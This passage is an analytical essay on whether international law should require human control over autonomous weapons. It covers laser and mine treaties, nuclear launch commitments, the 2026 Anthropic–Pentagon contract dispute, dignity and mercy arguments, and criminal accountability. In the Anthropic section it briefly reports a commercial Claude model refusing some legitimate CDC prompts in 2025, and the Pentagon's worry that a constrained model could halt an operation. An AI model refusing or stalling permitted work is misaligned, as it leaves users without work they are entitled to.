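The argument over blinding lasers is closer to the one over human control, because lawyers disagreed about what general IHL already prohibited. IHL prohibits weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. In 1988 a US Army legal review concluded that using lasers against people did not break this rule, since a soldier may lawfully kill an enemy and blinding him is no worse. Critics answered that lifelong blindness goes far beyond what is needed to put a soldier out of action.

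States adopted a ban in 1995 without settling the argument. Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons prohibits the use and transfer of laser weapons specifically designed to permanently blind people looking with the naked eye or ordinary corrective lenses. Loss of vision counts as seriously disabling if visual acuity is below 20/200, measured using both eyes. The protocol does not cover blindness that a rangefinder or other legitimate military laser causes incidentally, though users must take feasible precautions against it.

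The laser ban added to existing law if the Army's 1988 reading was correct, but its critics thought the law already prohibited these weapons. States adopted the ban despite this disagreement, and the United States later joined. A rule requiring some means of recall would likewise be redundant on Jensen's reading of the law but add something new on the American one. The laser ban suggests that states can settle such a disagreement by writing the rule, without first agreeing on what the old law required.

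Human Rights Watch also cites the protocol as proof that states can ban an emerging technology before anyone uses it in war and without harming its peaceful uses, such as eye surgery. But it concedes that blinding lasers are a narrower class than autonomous weapons. Blinding lasers were also easier to give up, because armies could keep the lasers they valued most, which measure distances and guide weapons.

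### Human control over nuclear launch

Governments have accepted human control over nuclear weapons for reasons that have little to do with targeting law. In its Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. It made this promise alongside safeguards against accidental and unauthorised launch. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House account of their meeting also covered the risks of military AI.

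Neither commitment depends on whether software could apply distinction and proportionality. If a program could assess a nuclear strike as well as any president's advisers, IHL might, on Jensen's reading, let it make the assessment, but the two commitments would still reserve the decision for a person. They do so because of the scale of a mistake, the impossibility of undoing it and the political authority of the person who decides.

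The American promise was also broader. It covered actions that inform the decision, which could include assessing whether an attack is under way, while the joint statement covered only the decision itself. A president who had a few minutes to respond to a software-generated warning, and no way of checking it, would still satisfy the joint statement.

Both commitments had weak legal standing from the start, and still did in late 2026. The posture review set policy for an administration that left office in January 2025, and it is unclear how far its successor considers itself bound by that commitment. The joint statement has no expiry date, but it is not a treaty and has no verification provisions. Congress gave the principle a firmer basis in the defence act of December 2024, which states as national policy that AI should not compromise the requirement of positive human action in carrying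 out a president's nuclear decisions. That provision remains law when the president changes, though a statement of policy is weaker than a prohibition.

The United States has not applied the phrase "human control" to conventional weapons. In March 2026 its delegation in Geneva rejected the term and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026). Treating the two differently is consistent, because a nuclear launch is one exceptional decision that belongs to one person, whereas an army at war makes thousands of decisions about conventional attacks. But a government that accepts human control over nuclear launch cannot object in principle to reserving a decision for people for reasons outside IHL.

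### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, fought over whether a supplier could insist on limits stricter than the law. Judge Rita Lin recounts the agreed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

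On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the proposed limits came from the company's knowledge of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The company also argued that giving up the limits would contradict its founding values, an objection that would remain even if its models became reliable enough.

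The government's argument was about authority. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in a statement quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

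On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could no longer do business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, so the company challenged the designations in two courts.

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech, denied it a fair process and exceeded its powers under one of the two laws. She noted that Anthropic's restriction was purely contractual, because the company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude or enforce the limit technically. She wrote that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

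On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's concern that an "overly constrained" model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail. The concern about refusals has some basis, since a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, although Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem and the Pentagon used a different version. At the hearing in May, one judge in the majority called the technology a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The majority thus treated unpredictability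 as a reason to distrust Anthropic, which had itself cited unreliability as its reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive since 2018.

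These rulings concern free speech, fair process and procurement law, so they do not settle whether IHL requires human control. The negotiations are more informative, because Anthropic wanted to permit a smaller set of uses than "all lawful uses", which is close to *L* but also takes American law into account. If the law already prohibited everything the company wanted to exclude, the restriction would not have prevented any lawful Pentagon operation. But it did exclude some uses that are probably lawful, such as using Claude to run an autonomous weapon in an empty desert, where a mistake would not endanger civilians.

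The Pentagon could also have had reason to reject a redundant restriction. A contract term gives the supplier a say in whether a particular use is allowed, and the supplier and the Pentagon may interpret the term differently. The dispute is therefore better evidence that it matters who sets the limits than that the Pentagon planned any particular autonomous weapon. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon avoided much of this problem by referring to existing policy requirements for human control, according to the Lieber Institute. But the Pentagon wrote those policies and can change them.

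### The Senate panel's proposal

Congress, rather than a company, could set the limits on autonomous weapons and military AI. On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence bill, which includes new rules on both. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the text largely followed a bill from the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and that the committee's Republican majority accepted it. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that the committee also took up much of Senator Mark Kelly's proposal to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

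The draft would turn the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" in Pentagon Directive 3000.09 into law, and require designs that let commanders exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. This would mean that operators must be able to supervise a system, receive adequate monitoring data, and intervene in or terminate its operation. The system would also need fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how it selected targets. A separate incident repository would track failures and near misses.

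These requirements cover what operators must be able to do, as well as how much care they must take. In Geneva, the United States accepted measures for stopping an engagement only "to the extent feasible", whereas the Senate draft would require weapons to be designed with a method of intervention or termination. A radar-truck munition that nobody can recall would probably fail this requirement, unless a two-hour timer counts as a method of termination. The committee still largely endorsed the Pentagon's adoption of autonomous weapons and urged it to "maximize uses" of the new technologies.

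The draft would flatly ban the use of autonomy and AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, a ban that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

None of this had become law by late October. The House had passed its defence bill, but the Senate text was still the committee's draft on 15 October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the two. A week later, *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (Center for American Progress, 2026) was still urging Congress to include robust guardrails in the final act. The Senate draft is evidence that senators of both parties saw a use for binding rules on top of IHL and Pentagon policy, though only for American forces.

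### Devices and relations

Those who object to a control requirement can reply that the weapons treaties are poor precedents because they regulate features an inspector can check, such as the number of submunitions, how long a mine stays active or what a laser is designed to do. Control is a relation between people and a machine, so it can change while the machine stays the same. A user has firm control over the radar-truck munition when she knows the desert traffic, but much less when she launches the same weapon near a town she knows nothing about. The United States also argues that no single threshold of control could suit every system and mission.

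This reply is right about lasers and largely right about cluster munitions. It is less convincing for mines, because under the Mine Ban Treaty a Claymore is lawful if a soldier sets it off but not if the victim does. That is a relation between a person and a weapon, although it leaves visible traces such as a tripwire. Amended Protocol II also weakens the point about a single threshold, since it sets different standards for different kinds of mine.

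Human Rights Watch also cites the bans on biological and chemical weapons as support. In a 1969 report, the UN secretary-general observed that users can control such agents in the air only as far as they can predict the weather. But although those treaties ban the weapons partly because they are hard to control, a weapon doesn't have to be uncontrollable to be banned. A chemical weapon remains banned even on a windless day when its user can predict exactly where the gas will go. A control requirement would make legality depend on control, which is a harder test to apply.

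The nuclear commitments do use human control as the test, without naming any device. They are easy to state because they concern one decision and a known person, and no treaty body has to judge whether anyone has complied. Additional Protocol I is a better answer to the objectors. As Human Rights Watch notes, its rules on protecting civilians begin with a general duty of distinction and then add more specific provisions. The rules of distinction and proportionality do not name devices either, and using the same type of bomb can be lawful in one place and unlawful in another.

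The objection does limit what a control rule could copy from the earlier treaties. States could require hardware that supports some parts of control, as the Senate committee proposed with its monitoring data and means of intervention. They could also set limits on area and time for particular classes of weapon, as they did for mines. An inspector could then check whether the radar-truck munition has a timer and a recall link. He could not tell from the munition whether the commander knew about the 2,000 lorries near the town, so the part of the rule about her knowledge would still have to govern her conduct.

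## The moral argument from human dignity

Many campaigners and some lawyers would require human decisions on grounds of human dignity, even where software is just as accurate. They hold that letting a machine decide who dies is wrong in itself, however well the machine follows the law.

### A machine that obeys every rule

A hypothetical munition finds and attacks enemy fighters, following every targeting rule at least as well as a good soldier would. It does not target civilians, recognises when fighters have surrendered or are wounded, and breaks off an attack when the expected civilian harm becomes excessive. A commander has assessed the mission before launch, as the ICRC thinks IHL requires, but nobody decides whether to kill each individual. The munition finds and kills a fighter bathing alone in a stream, who is a lawful target because he has not surrendered.

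If IHL allows this attack, but it is still wrong because no human decided on it, a rule against it would add something to IHL. In the terms of the earlier test, the attack lies in *L* but outside *C*. *Programmed to Obey* (Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025) makes the same assumption of full compliance, which sets aside the usual disputes about error rates. But even if the attack is wrong, it does not follow that any law forbids it. And someone who sees nothing wrong with it may still want human control over real machines, which make mistakes.

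### Killing without deliberation

In a 2013 report, Christof Heyns, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether letting machines decide whom to kill is inherently wrong, even if they obey IHL and save lives on average. He observed that most legal and moral codes leave decisions about taking life to humans. In war, too, he argued, a human has to make the decision and take responsibility for each death. A machine cannot do this, because it has neither morality nor mortality. If an army delegates the decision, nobody deliberates even when there is time to, and nobody is morally responsible for the death. "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter," he said when he presented the report, according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. As a comparison, he noted that people let machines help umpires with line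 calls, but legal systems are reluctant even to try defendants in their absence.

Heyns drew partly on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who argued in 2012 that a system of justice for humans must rely on human reason. "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes," Asaro wrote, in a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote. Heyns took him to mean that IHL implicitly requires a human decision to use lethal force, and that any killing without one is arbitrary. If IHL already requires this, a new control requirement is redundant. Heyns's own moral argument does not depend on what IHL contains, so it better supports the claim that a new rule would add something.

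Older weapons are a problem for both men's arguments. An artillery officer who shells a trench does not deliberate about the soldiers in it, and a mine kills whoever steps on it. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems* points out that drone operators often watch their targets for hours and know far more about them than an artillery officer or a bombardier does. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), some older weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar emissions, are themselves autonomous under a broad definition.

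Heller's two further examples are the CAPTOR, a naval mine that releases a homing torpedo, and "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at a place without knowing who is there. Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that critics most fear weapons that use AI to identify a much wider range of targets than the CAPTOR does. They add that a soldier who fires at an unseen enemy still understands what killing a person means and can take responsibility for it. But the commander who launches the munition also understands that it will kill people, and she can take responsibility for that.

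So if Heyns's argument requires deliberation about each person, it condemns most artillery, and if general deliberation beforehand is enough, the commander has already satisfied it. His report may avoid this problem, because in it he objects to losing the moment of deliberation "in those cases where it may be feasible". Gunners cannot consider individuals they cannot see, but a munition that circles for two hours with a camera could send an operator a picture of the bather and wait for the operator's decision. On this reading, the army does wrong by giving up a feasible chance to deliberate.

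### Respect for the person attacked

Other versions concern what the attacker owes the victim. A post on the ICRC's law and policy blog discusses the argument, which goes back to Immanuel Kant, that nobody may treat a human being as a mere object. Aaron Johnson and Sidney Axinn concluded from this idea that giving a programmed machine the ability to "decide" to kill a human abandons the concept of human dignity. Heyns (2017) called such a killing "death by algorithm" and wrote that the victim cannot make even a futile appeal to the enemy's humanity, because only a machine is on the other side.

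The philosopher Robert Sparrow developed the idea of respect most carefully. Following Thomas Nagel, he argued that soldiers must treat even their enemies as persons, which requires a relationship between one human being and another. When a robot picks the target, that relationship seems missing. But Sparrow recognized that unless the robot is a moral agent, it is a tool, and the officer who launches it may have much the same relationship to its victims as an officer who fires a cruise missile at a set of coordinates.

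Sparrow based his argument on what the choice of weapon expresses. Mutilating a corpse causes the dead no pain, yet people widely regard it as a war crime because it shows contempt for a human being. Sparrow took the public's revulsion at killer robots as a sign that using one shows similar contempt. He accepted that this argument is weaker than critics of the weapons might like, because what counts as respect depends partly on convention, but he thought it strong enough to justify a treaty.

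The appeal to convention makes it easier to distinguish autonomous weapons from older ones, since most people do not regard artillery as an insult to those it kills. But conventions change, and on this argument, using autonomous weapons would stop being wrong in this way if people got used to them. Some of the revulsion may also come from a belief that robots would kill the wrong people. The machine in the thought experiment would not, so polls about real robots are poor evidence of how people would regard it.

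The people in danger may care more about surviving than about who makes the decision. If the machine kills fewer civilians than soldiers would, civilians nearby have good reason to prefer it, and choosing the safer weapon may be the best way to respect them. Sparrow answered that civilians who must choose between two unwanted threats do not meaningfully consent to the smaller one. He is right about consent, but they still have an interest in staying alive. The fighter in the stream, however, is a lawful target for both a soldier and the munition, and a soldier might let him go, so his interest in surviving favours human control.

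*Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that precise weapons that kill at once might even improve dignity in war, because they spare people a slow and degrading death. That benefit would come from a weapon's accuracy and warhead, and an army could have both while a human still chose the targets.

Critics also doubt that dignity can single out autonomous weapons. Sharkey (2018) concludes that they offend against human dignity in several senses but that other weapons and technologies do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone. Kahn writes in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* that those who want a ban have struggled to agree on a property that all of these weapons have and no others do. This is a serious problem for a ban that covers only autonomous weapons, but it matters less for a control requirement, which could forbid a wrong that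 autonomous weapons share with mines.

### Discretion and mercy

Lieblich and Benvenisti (2016), in *The obligation to exercise discretion in warfare*, approach the problem through administrative law, which governs how officials use their powers. They describe modern warfare as states exercising executive power against individuals, and infer that those who wield this power must use proper discretion. As a rough comparison, a licensing officer who applies a fixed formula to every application without reading any neglects his duty, even if a careful colleague would have reached the same results. Likewise, nobody considered the case of the man in the stream, so the army neglected its duty despite the munition's perfect record.

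The comparison has weak points. Officials often bind themselves by general rules in advance, and many lawyers would deny that a state owes enemy soldiers the duties it owes to applicants for a licence. Artillery is a problem here too. But Lieblich and Benvenisti argue that autonomous weapons are already unlawful. If they are right, a human control requirement adds to the three targeting duties but not to existing law.

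Shany and Shereshevsky start from the fact that IHL permits attacks on lawful targets but never requires them. They retell a story from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War, in which he did not shoot an enemy who ran along the top of a trench holding up his trousers, because he saw a fellow creature and no longer a "Fascist". IHL would have allowed the shot, and a machine that used all the force the law allows would have fired.

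They care that a human attacker could decide not to attack, whether out of compassion, on principle or on a whim. This possibility preserves the soldier's own agency and gives the target some hope. Once a machine has replaced the soldier, the outcome is fixed in advance for both. They also fear, as a practical matter, that lawful machines might always use all the force that IHL permits against every lawful target, whereas armies now use only part of it.

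They require that a human be able to intervene while the weapon is engaging a target, so limits on area and time set before launch are not enough. But their standard for human choice is low. They think a soldier who defers to software under pressure still has a choice, as long as he is formally able to refuse. Even the operator with five seconds to approve each strike would seem to meet that standard.

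That is hard to reconcile with the story about the trousers. Schwarz and Renic discuss an American targeting system whose users may have to approve as many as 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds. Those users can refuse, but they have little chance of noticing anything about a person that might make them refuse. An argument that relies on mercy should require an operator who can see the target and has time to think.

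Soldiers also kill out of rage and fear. Heller objects that anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare must also count the civilians they deliberately kill. He also argues that sparing a lawful target can make war less humane overall. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that they value the choice itself, not the emotions behind it. This avoids the objection, but makes it harder to see why a soldier's freedom to spare someone on a whim should matter so much when it also allows him to commit murder.

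Another reply, in *Crimes of Dispassion* (Renic and Schwarz, 2023), is that systematic killing has accompanied some of the worst episodes in history, so removing rage does not make an army humane. This is a good warning about what governments might do with obedient machines, but the machine in the thought experiment cannot carry out a massacre, because it complies with IHL.

Shany and Shereshevsky concede that their case would be weaker if engineers built a weapon that sometimes held fire when the law allowed it to shoot. For example, an army could program the weapon to spare a soldier bathing in a stream. But he would survive only because someone had written that exception in advance.

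### The price in civilian lives

Heller's broader complaint is that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who perceives the world accurately, reasons well, is free of negative emotions and reliably does what he has decided to do. Psychological research on bias, stress and fatigue suggests that real soldiers fall far short of this. The complaint damages the empirical claim that humans obey IHL better than machines, but it does less harm to the dignity argument. Schwarz and Renic reply that critics need not think that humans in war are good, only that a machine has no conception of what a life is worth or of how terrible a violent death is.

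Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, asks why a lack of such understanding should make war more violent. Even if it doesn't, someone who argues from dignity can hold that killing without that understanding is wrong whatever its effects. The harder question Heller raises is what could justify extra civilian deaths to avoid that wrong.

The answers differ less than the tone of the debate suggests. Let *h* be the number of IHL violations expected from human soldiers in 100 attacks of a given kind, and *m* the number expected from machines.

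- Heller would permit the machines if *m* ≤ *h* in that kind of combat, and he would make the state that wants to use them prove it.
- Shany and Shereshevsky would permit them only if *m* ≤ *h* − *d*, where *d* is an improvement large enough to make up for the loss of human choice. They too put the burden on the state, preferably during its legal review of the weapon, but they suggest no value for *d*.
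- Heyns wrote in 2013 that if such killing is wrong in principle, no level of technical competence can justify it. No value of *m* would then be low enough.

Suppose human soldiers would commit ten violations. A machine that also commits ten would satisfy only Heller. One that commits six might also satisfy Shany and Shereshevsky, but even one that commits none would not satisfy Heyns. The dignity argument is most persuasive when the machine and the soldiers would commit equally many violations, because requiring human control then causes no additional civilian deaths, though more soldiers may die. The argument becomes harder to defend as the machine's violations fall further below the soldiers'. Heller notes that Sparrow, whom he calls a "soft" deontologist, would change his mind if the machines proved better. *Burden of Proof in the Autonomous Weapons Debate* (2024) places the burden on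 people who ask governments to give up a potentially transformative technology, and argues that duty and dignity are too doubtful a basis for meeting it.

### The Martens clause

Some lawyers think IHL already has a way of turning such moral claims into law. They point to the Martens clause, named after the Russian delegate who proposed it at the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that treaties do not cover. An older version is in the preamble to the Hague Convention of 1907, to which the United States is a party.

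Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On a modest reading, it only confirms that conduct is not automatically lawful when no treaty prohibits it, because customary law still applies. Others use the clause to interpret unclear rules, in which case it could support the ICRC's reading of Article 57 over Jensen's. On the most ambitious reading, considerations of humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by themselves. Heyns leaned towards this reading in the United Nations report, where he wrote that the clause prohibits weapons that run counter to the dictates of public conscience. Only this reading would turn the dignity argument directly into a legal ban.

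Shany and Shereshevsky think interpreters could use the clause to fill a gap in IHL, but they see two dangers. The first is that states may ignore a duty derived this way. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance that used the principles of humanity and military necessity to derive a duty to use the least harmful means, even against lawful targets, and key states and commentators largely rejected it. The second danger is that military lawyers could use the same method to derive new permissions from military necessity, such as permission to attack a militant group's financial assets. Shany and Shereshevsky would therefore prefer that states write a new rule on human control.

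There may be no gap to fill. The United States and Israel would say that the law of targeting already covers autonomous weapons. Public conscience is also hard to measure. More than 100 states pushed for new law in November 2026, which is some evidence of it, but they had several reasons besides dignity. An advocate whose argument from the clause succeeded would have shown that IHL already forbids the attack at the stream. A control requirement would then be redundant, though useful for clarifying the law.

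### Human rights law as a separate source

A control requirement that goes beyond IHL could still fall within existing law, because human rights law also protects life and dignity. Article 6 of the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids states to deprive anyone of life arbitrarily, and it still applies in wartime.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, discussed autonomous weapons in General Comment 36, its 2019 guidance on the right to life. It said that developing such weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raises difficult legal and ethical questions, and that states should not develop or use them unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. Heyns and Shany both sat on the Committee at the time. The comment is not binding, and the Committee asked states to assess the weapons without specifying what they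 must conclude.

IHL normally determines what counts as arbitrary in battle. According to the International Court of Justice, it is the *lex specialis* for the conduct of hostilities, meaning the more specific law, which takes priority. Killing the fighter in the stream is therefore not arbitrary, because IHL allows it. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this conclusion by arguing that IHL does not address the dignity of people whom machines attack, just as it barely addresses privacy and data protection. Lawyers increasingly look to human rights law on privacy even during wars, and Shany and Shereshevsky think lawyers could do the same for human control.

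The analogy with privacy is imperfect because IHL has few rules on personal data but very detailed ones on who may be killed. A human rights rule that forbade an otherwise lawful attack would look more like a conflict with IHL than a way to fill a gap in it. The two authors acknowledge that human rights law has almost never governed targeting decisions, and they are unsure that states would accept their view. The United States has also long denied that the Covenant binds it outside its territory. Still, if they are right, their argument defeats the objection that IHL already requires all the human involvement that the law should demand. But sceptics could then say that a new treaty merely repeats human rights law.

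Human rights law is a much firmer basis outside armed conflict. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that if armies acquire autonomous weapons that target people, police and security forces might use them too, probably in breach of these rules. A special ban on police use would therefore add little to the law, but it might discourage states from building the weapons.

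### Radar trucks and the people inside them

The dignity argument is about killing people, so it gives no reason to object when an automatic gun destroys an incoming missile or a munition hits an unmanned radar. Heyns limited his concern to force against people. A crewed radar truck is harder to classify, because a strike on it also kills the crew, whom nobody has considered individually.

Amoroso and Tamburrini treat crewed vehicles and occupied buildings like human targets. Even where there are no civilians, they would require a human to approve each attack, partly to check for people who are *hors de combat*. The ICRC's proposed ban is narrower and would cover weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, and weapons whose target profile represents people. It would not cover a munition that targets radar trucks, even though its strikes kill the crews.

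Amoroso and Tamburrini's line follows more naturally from the argument about mercy. A crew member who gets out of his truck to wash is as much a fellow creature as the man in the stream, and an operator with a camera might spare him. But their line would also cover SMArt 155, which searches for armoured vehicles with crews inside, and the homing torpedo in a CAPTOR, which sinks submarines. States have accepted such weapons for decades, and few people regard them as an affront to dignity. The ICRC's line fits the public's intuitions better, but someone who argues from dignity would have to explain why it matters whether the sensors respond to the man or to his truck. One possible explanation is that an army that writes a target profile of a human being has made people as such the target, whereas the crew die because they are inside a military object.

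For weapons that target people, the choice between a control requirement and a ban matters less. If a human must choose or approve each person whom a weapon attacks, the weapon is no longer autonomous in the sense used here. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, by Rosert and Sauer, calls for a ban because humans should always make life-and-death decisions on the battlefield. A strict control requirement would also ensure that they do. The requirement would cover combatants too, whom an argument based only on protecting civilians leaves out.

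The two approaches diverge when a human supervises the weapon and can stop it but does not have to approve each shot, as with a sentry gun that fires on anyone who enters a closed border zone unless its operator intervenes. Shany and Shereshevsky would accept the operator's veto as control, while Amoroso and Tamburrini would require her approval before the gun fires. The ICRC's ban would prohibit the gun altogether, but for reasons that go beyond dignity, including the difficulty of recognising surrender and the risk that others will acquire or modify such weapons. If the operator can see each person and has time to refuse, the dignity argument alone does not clearly justify banning the gun.

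## Accountability under criminal law and state responsibility

Campaigners also want human control so that someone can be held responsible for unlawful deaths. Stop Killer Robots told the expert group in March 2026 that meaningful accountability "can only be possible if there is meaningful human control over weapons systems" (*Box V*). If that is true, a control requirement would help courts enforce the targeting duties, and so would add something to them even if it did not ban any attack that is now lawful.

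### The responsibility gap

The worry predates the campaign. In *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, Gaeta (2024) credits Andreas Matthias with describing it first, in 2004. Matthias argued that machines which learn from their surroundings will make mistakes that neither their makers nor their users could foresee, so society must either accept harm for which nobody is responsible or do without the machines.

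Sparrow applied this to war in a 2007 article, "Killer Robots". He started from the premise that armies fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the people they kill. He argued that nobody can when an autonomous weapon does the killing, because the programmer may have warned the army that the machine would make unexpected choices, the commanding officer cannot control those choices, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. He concluded that using such weapons would be unethical. His argument is strongest for machines that nobody can predict and weaker for the radar-truck munition, which has a fixed target profile and a known error rate.

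*Mind the Gap* (2015), by Human Rights Watch and a Harvard Law School clinic, accepts that a court could convict someone who deliberately used an autonomous weapon to kill civilians. It argues that in most other cases operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers would escape both criminal and civil liability, so the law would neither deter future killings nor give victims justice. It therefore recommends a ban on these weapons.

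Heller replied that the law already leaves such a gap. In a long war, a normally reliable cruise missile will eventually go astray and kill civilians, and the soldier who fired it commits no crime if he had no reason to suspect a fault. Heller thinks the gap counts against autonomous weapons only if it is larger for them than for human soldiers. Governments add that people and states always remain responsible, a principle also included in the draft elements.

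### Who attacked the bus?

Suppose the munition mistakes a bus for a radar truck and destroys it, killing 30 civilians. A crime usually consists of an act and a state of mind. Human Rights Watch treats the munition as committing the act, so no court can try the perpetrator. Gaeta rejects this because the war crimes concerning unlawful attacks consist of directing or launching an attack, which a person does whatever weapon she chooses. Even if a malfunction changes what the weapon hits, the person who launched it is still the attacker.

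Gaeta's account fits the munition better, since the commander decided to use force in that area and used the munition to carry out her decision. The account removes one supposed gap in accountability, but the commander's guilt still depends on what she knew and wanted.

Two treaties define the crime differently. The Rome Statute of 1998, which set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), punishes "intentionally" directing attacks against civilians. Under Additional Protocol I, making civilians the object of attack is a grave breach, which states must prosecute, if the attacker acts "wilfully" and causes death or serious injury. The likely results for the bus are:

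| The commander | ICC crime? | Grave breach of Protocol I? | Is her state responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wanted to hit the bus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Was virtually certain that the munition would hit civilians | Probably | Probably | Yes |
| Knew of a serious risk and took it | Probably not | Yes, on the usual reading | Yes |
| Was unaware of a risk she should have noticed | No | No | Yes, if she neglected a feasible precaution |
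| Took every feasible precaution | No | No | Disputed |

Programmers are harder to hold criminally liable than commanders. A war crime needs a link to an armed conflict, and Gaeta points out that programmers usually work in peacetime, on weapons not meant for any particular war. The legal scholar Marta Bo thinks that programmers could still be liable if they could foresee the crime. Gaeta suggests another approach, reading the duty to review new weapons as binding the individuals who carry out the review, but she acknowledges that the idea still needs testing.

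### Intent and near-certainty

Criminal responsibility is easiest to establish when the commander intends the harm. If she knows that a certain model of bus triggers the munition, and sends the munition to a bus station to kill the passengers, the weapon's autonomy is no defence.

A crime is harder to prove when the accused wanted it to happen but could not predict what the weapon would do. Greipl's *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes* (2023) gives the example of a learning weapon used to kill people who are *hors de combat*. If the definition of a crime includes a consequence, such as a death, the prosecutor may have to prove that the accused knew it would follow "in the ordinary course of events", which is difficult when the system is unpredictable. The problem is smaller in the bus example because the Rome Statute's attack crimes punish conduct and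 do not require a particular result, as Opinio Juris' *Three Individual Criminal Responsibility Gaps with Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022) explains.

If the commander did not want to hit civilians but foresaw it, the ICC's appeals judges require virtual certainty that it will occur, according to Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*. Suppose buses trigger the munition as often as lorries do. Near the town, with 2,000 civilian vehicles in view, the chance of at least one wrong strike is about 86 per cent. The chance reaches 99 per cent only with about 4,600 vehicles in view. No court has put a number on virtual certainty, but a defence lawyer could argue that 86 per cent falls short.

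The prosecutor would also have to classify the attack. If the wrong strikes count as incidental harm, the relevant ICC crime is launching an attack knowing that the civilian harm will be "clearly excessive". That is harder to prove than a breach of the ordinary proportionality rule, which does not include the word "clearly". If the attack was indiscriminate, as the ICRC would probably say, the prosecutor could not charge it as such, because the Rome Statute has no general crime of indiscriminate attack. The mission near the town could therefore violate IHL without being a crime that the ICC can punish.

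### Why lawyers disagree about recklessness

A commander who launches a munition knowing that it may well hit civilians is reckless. The Rome Statute requires intent and knowledge unless a provision states otherwise, and it defines knowledge of a consequence as awareness that the consequence will occur, not merely that it may. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) concludes that the Statute excludes recklessness, and cites the ICC's case against the Congolese militia leader Germain Katanga as confirmation.

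Protocol I's "wilfully" is broader than the Rome Statute's "intentionally". In its 1987 commentary, the ICRC interprets "wilfully" as including recklessness. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. Some lawyers would read "intentionally" in the same way. Gaeta, following Bo, explains that the ICC can punish most kinds of indiscriminate attack if "intentionally" covers serious risk-taking, but that otherwise most go unpunished. That is a good reason to want the broader reading, but weak evidence that the drafters chose it.

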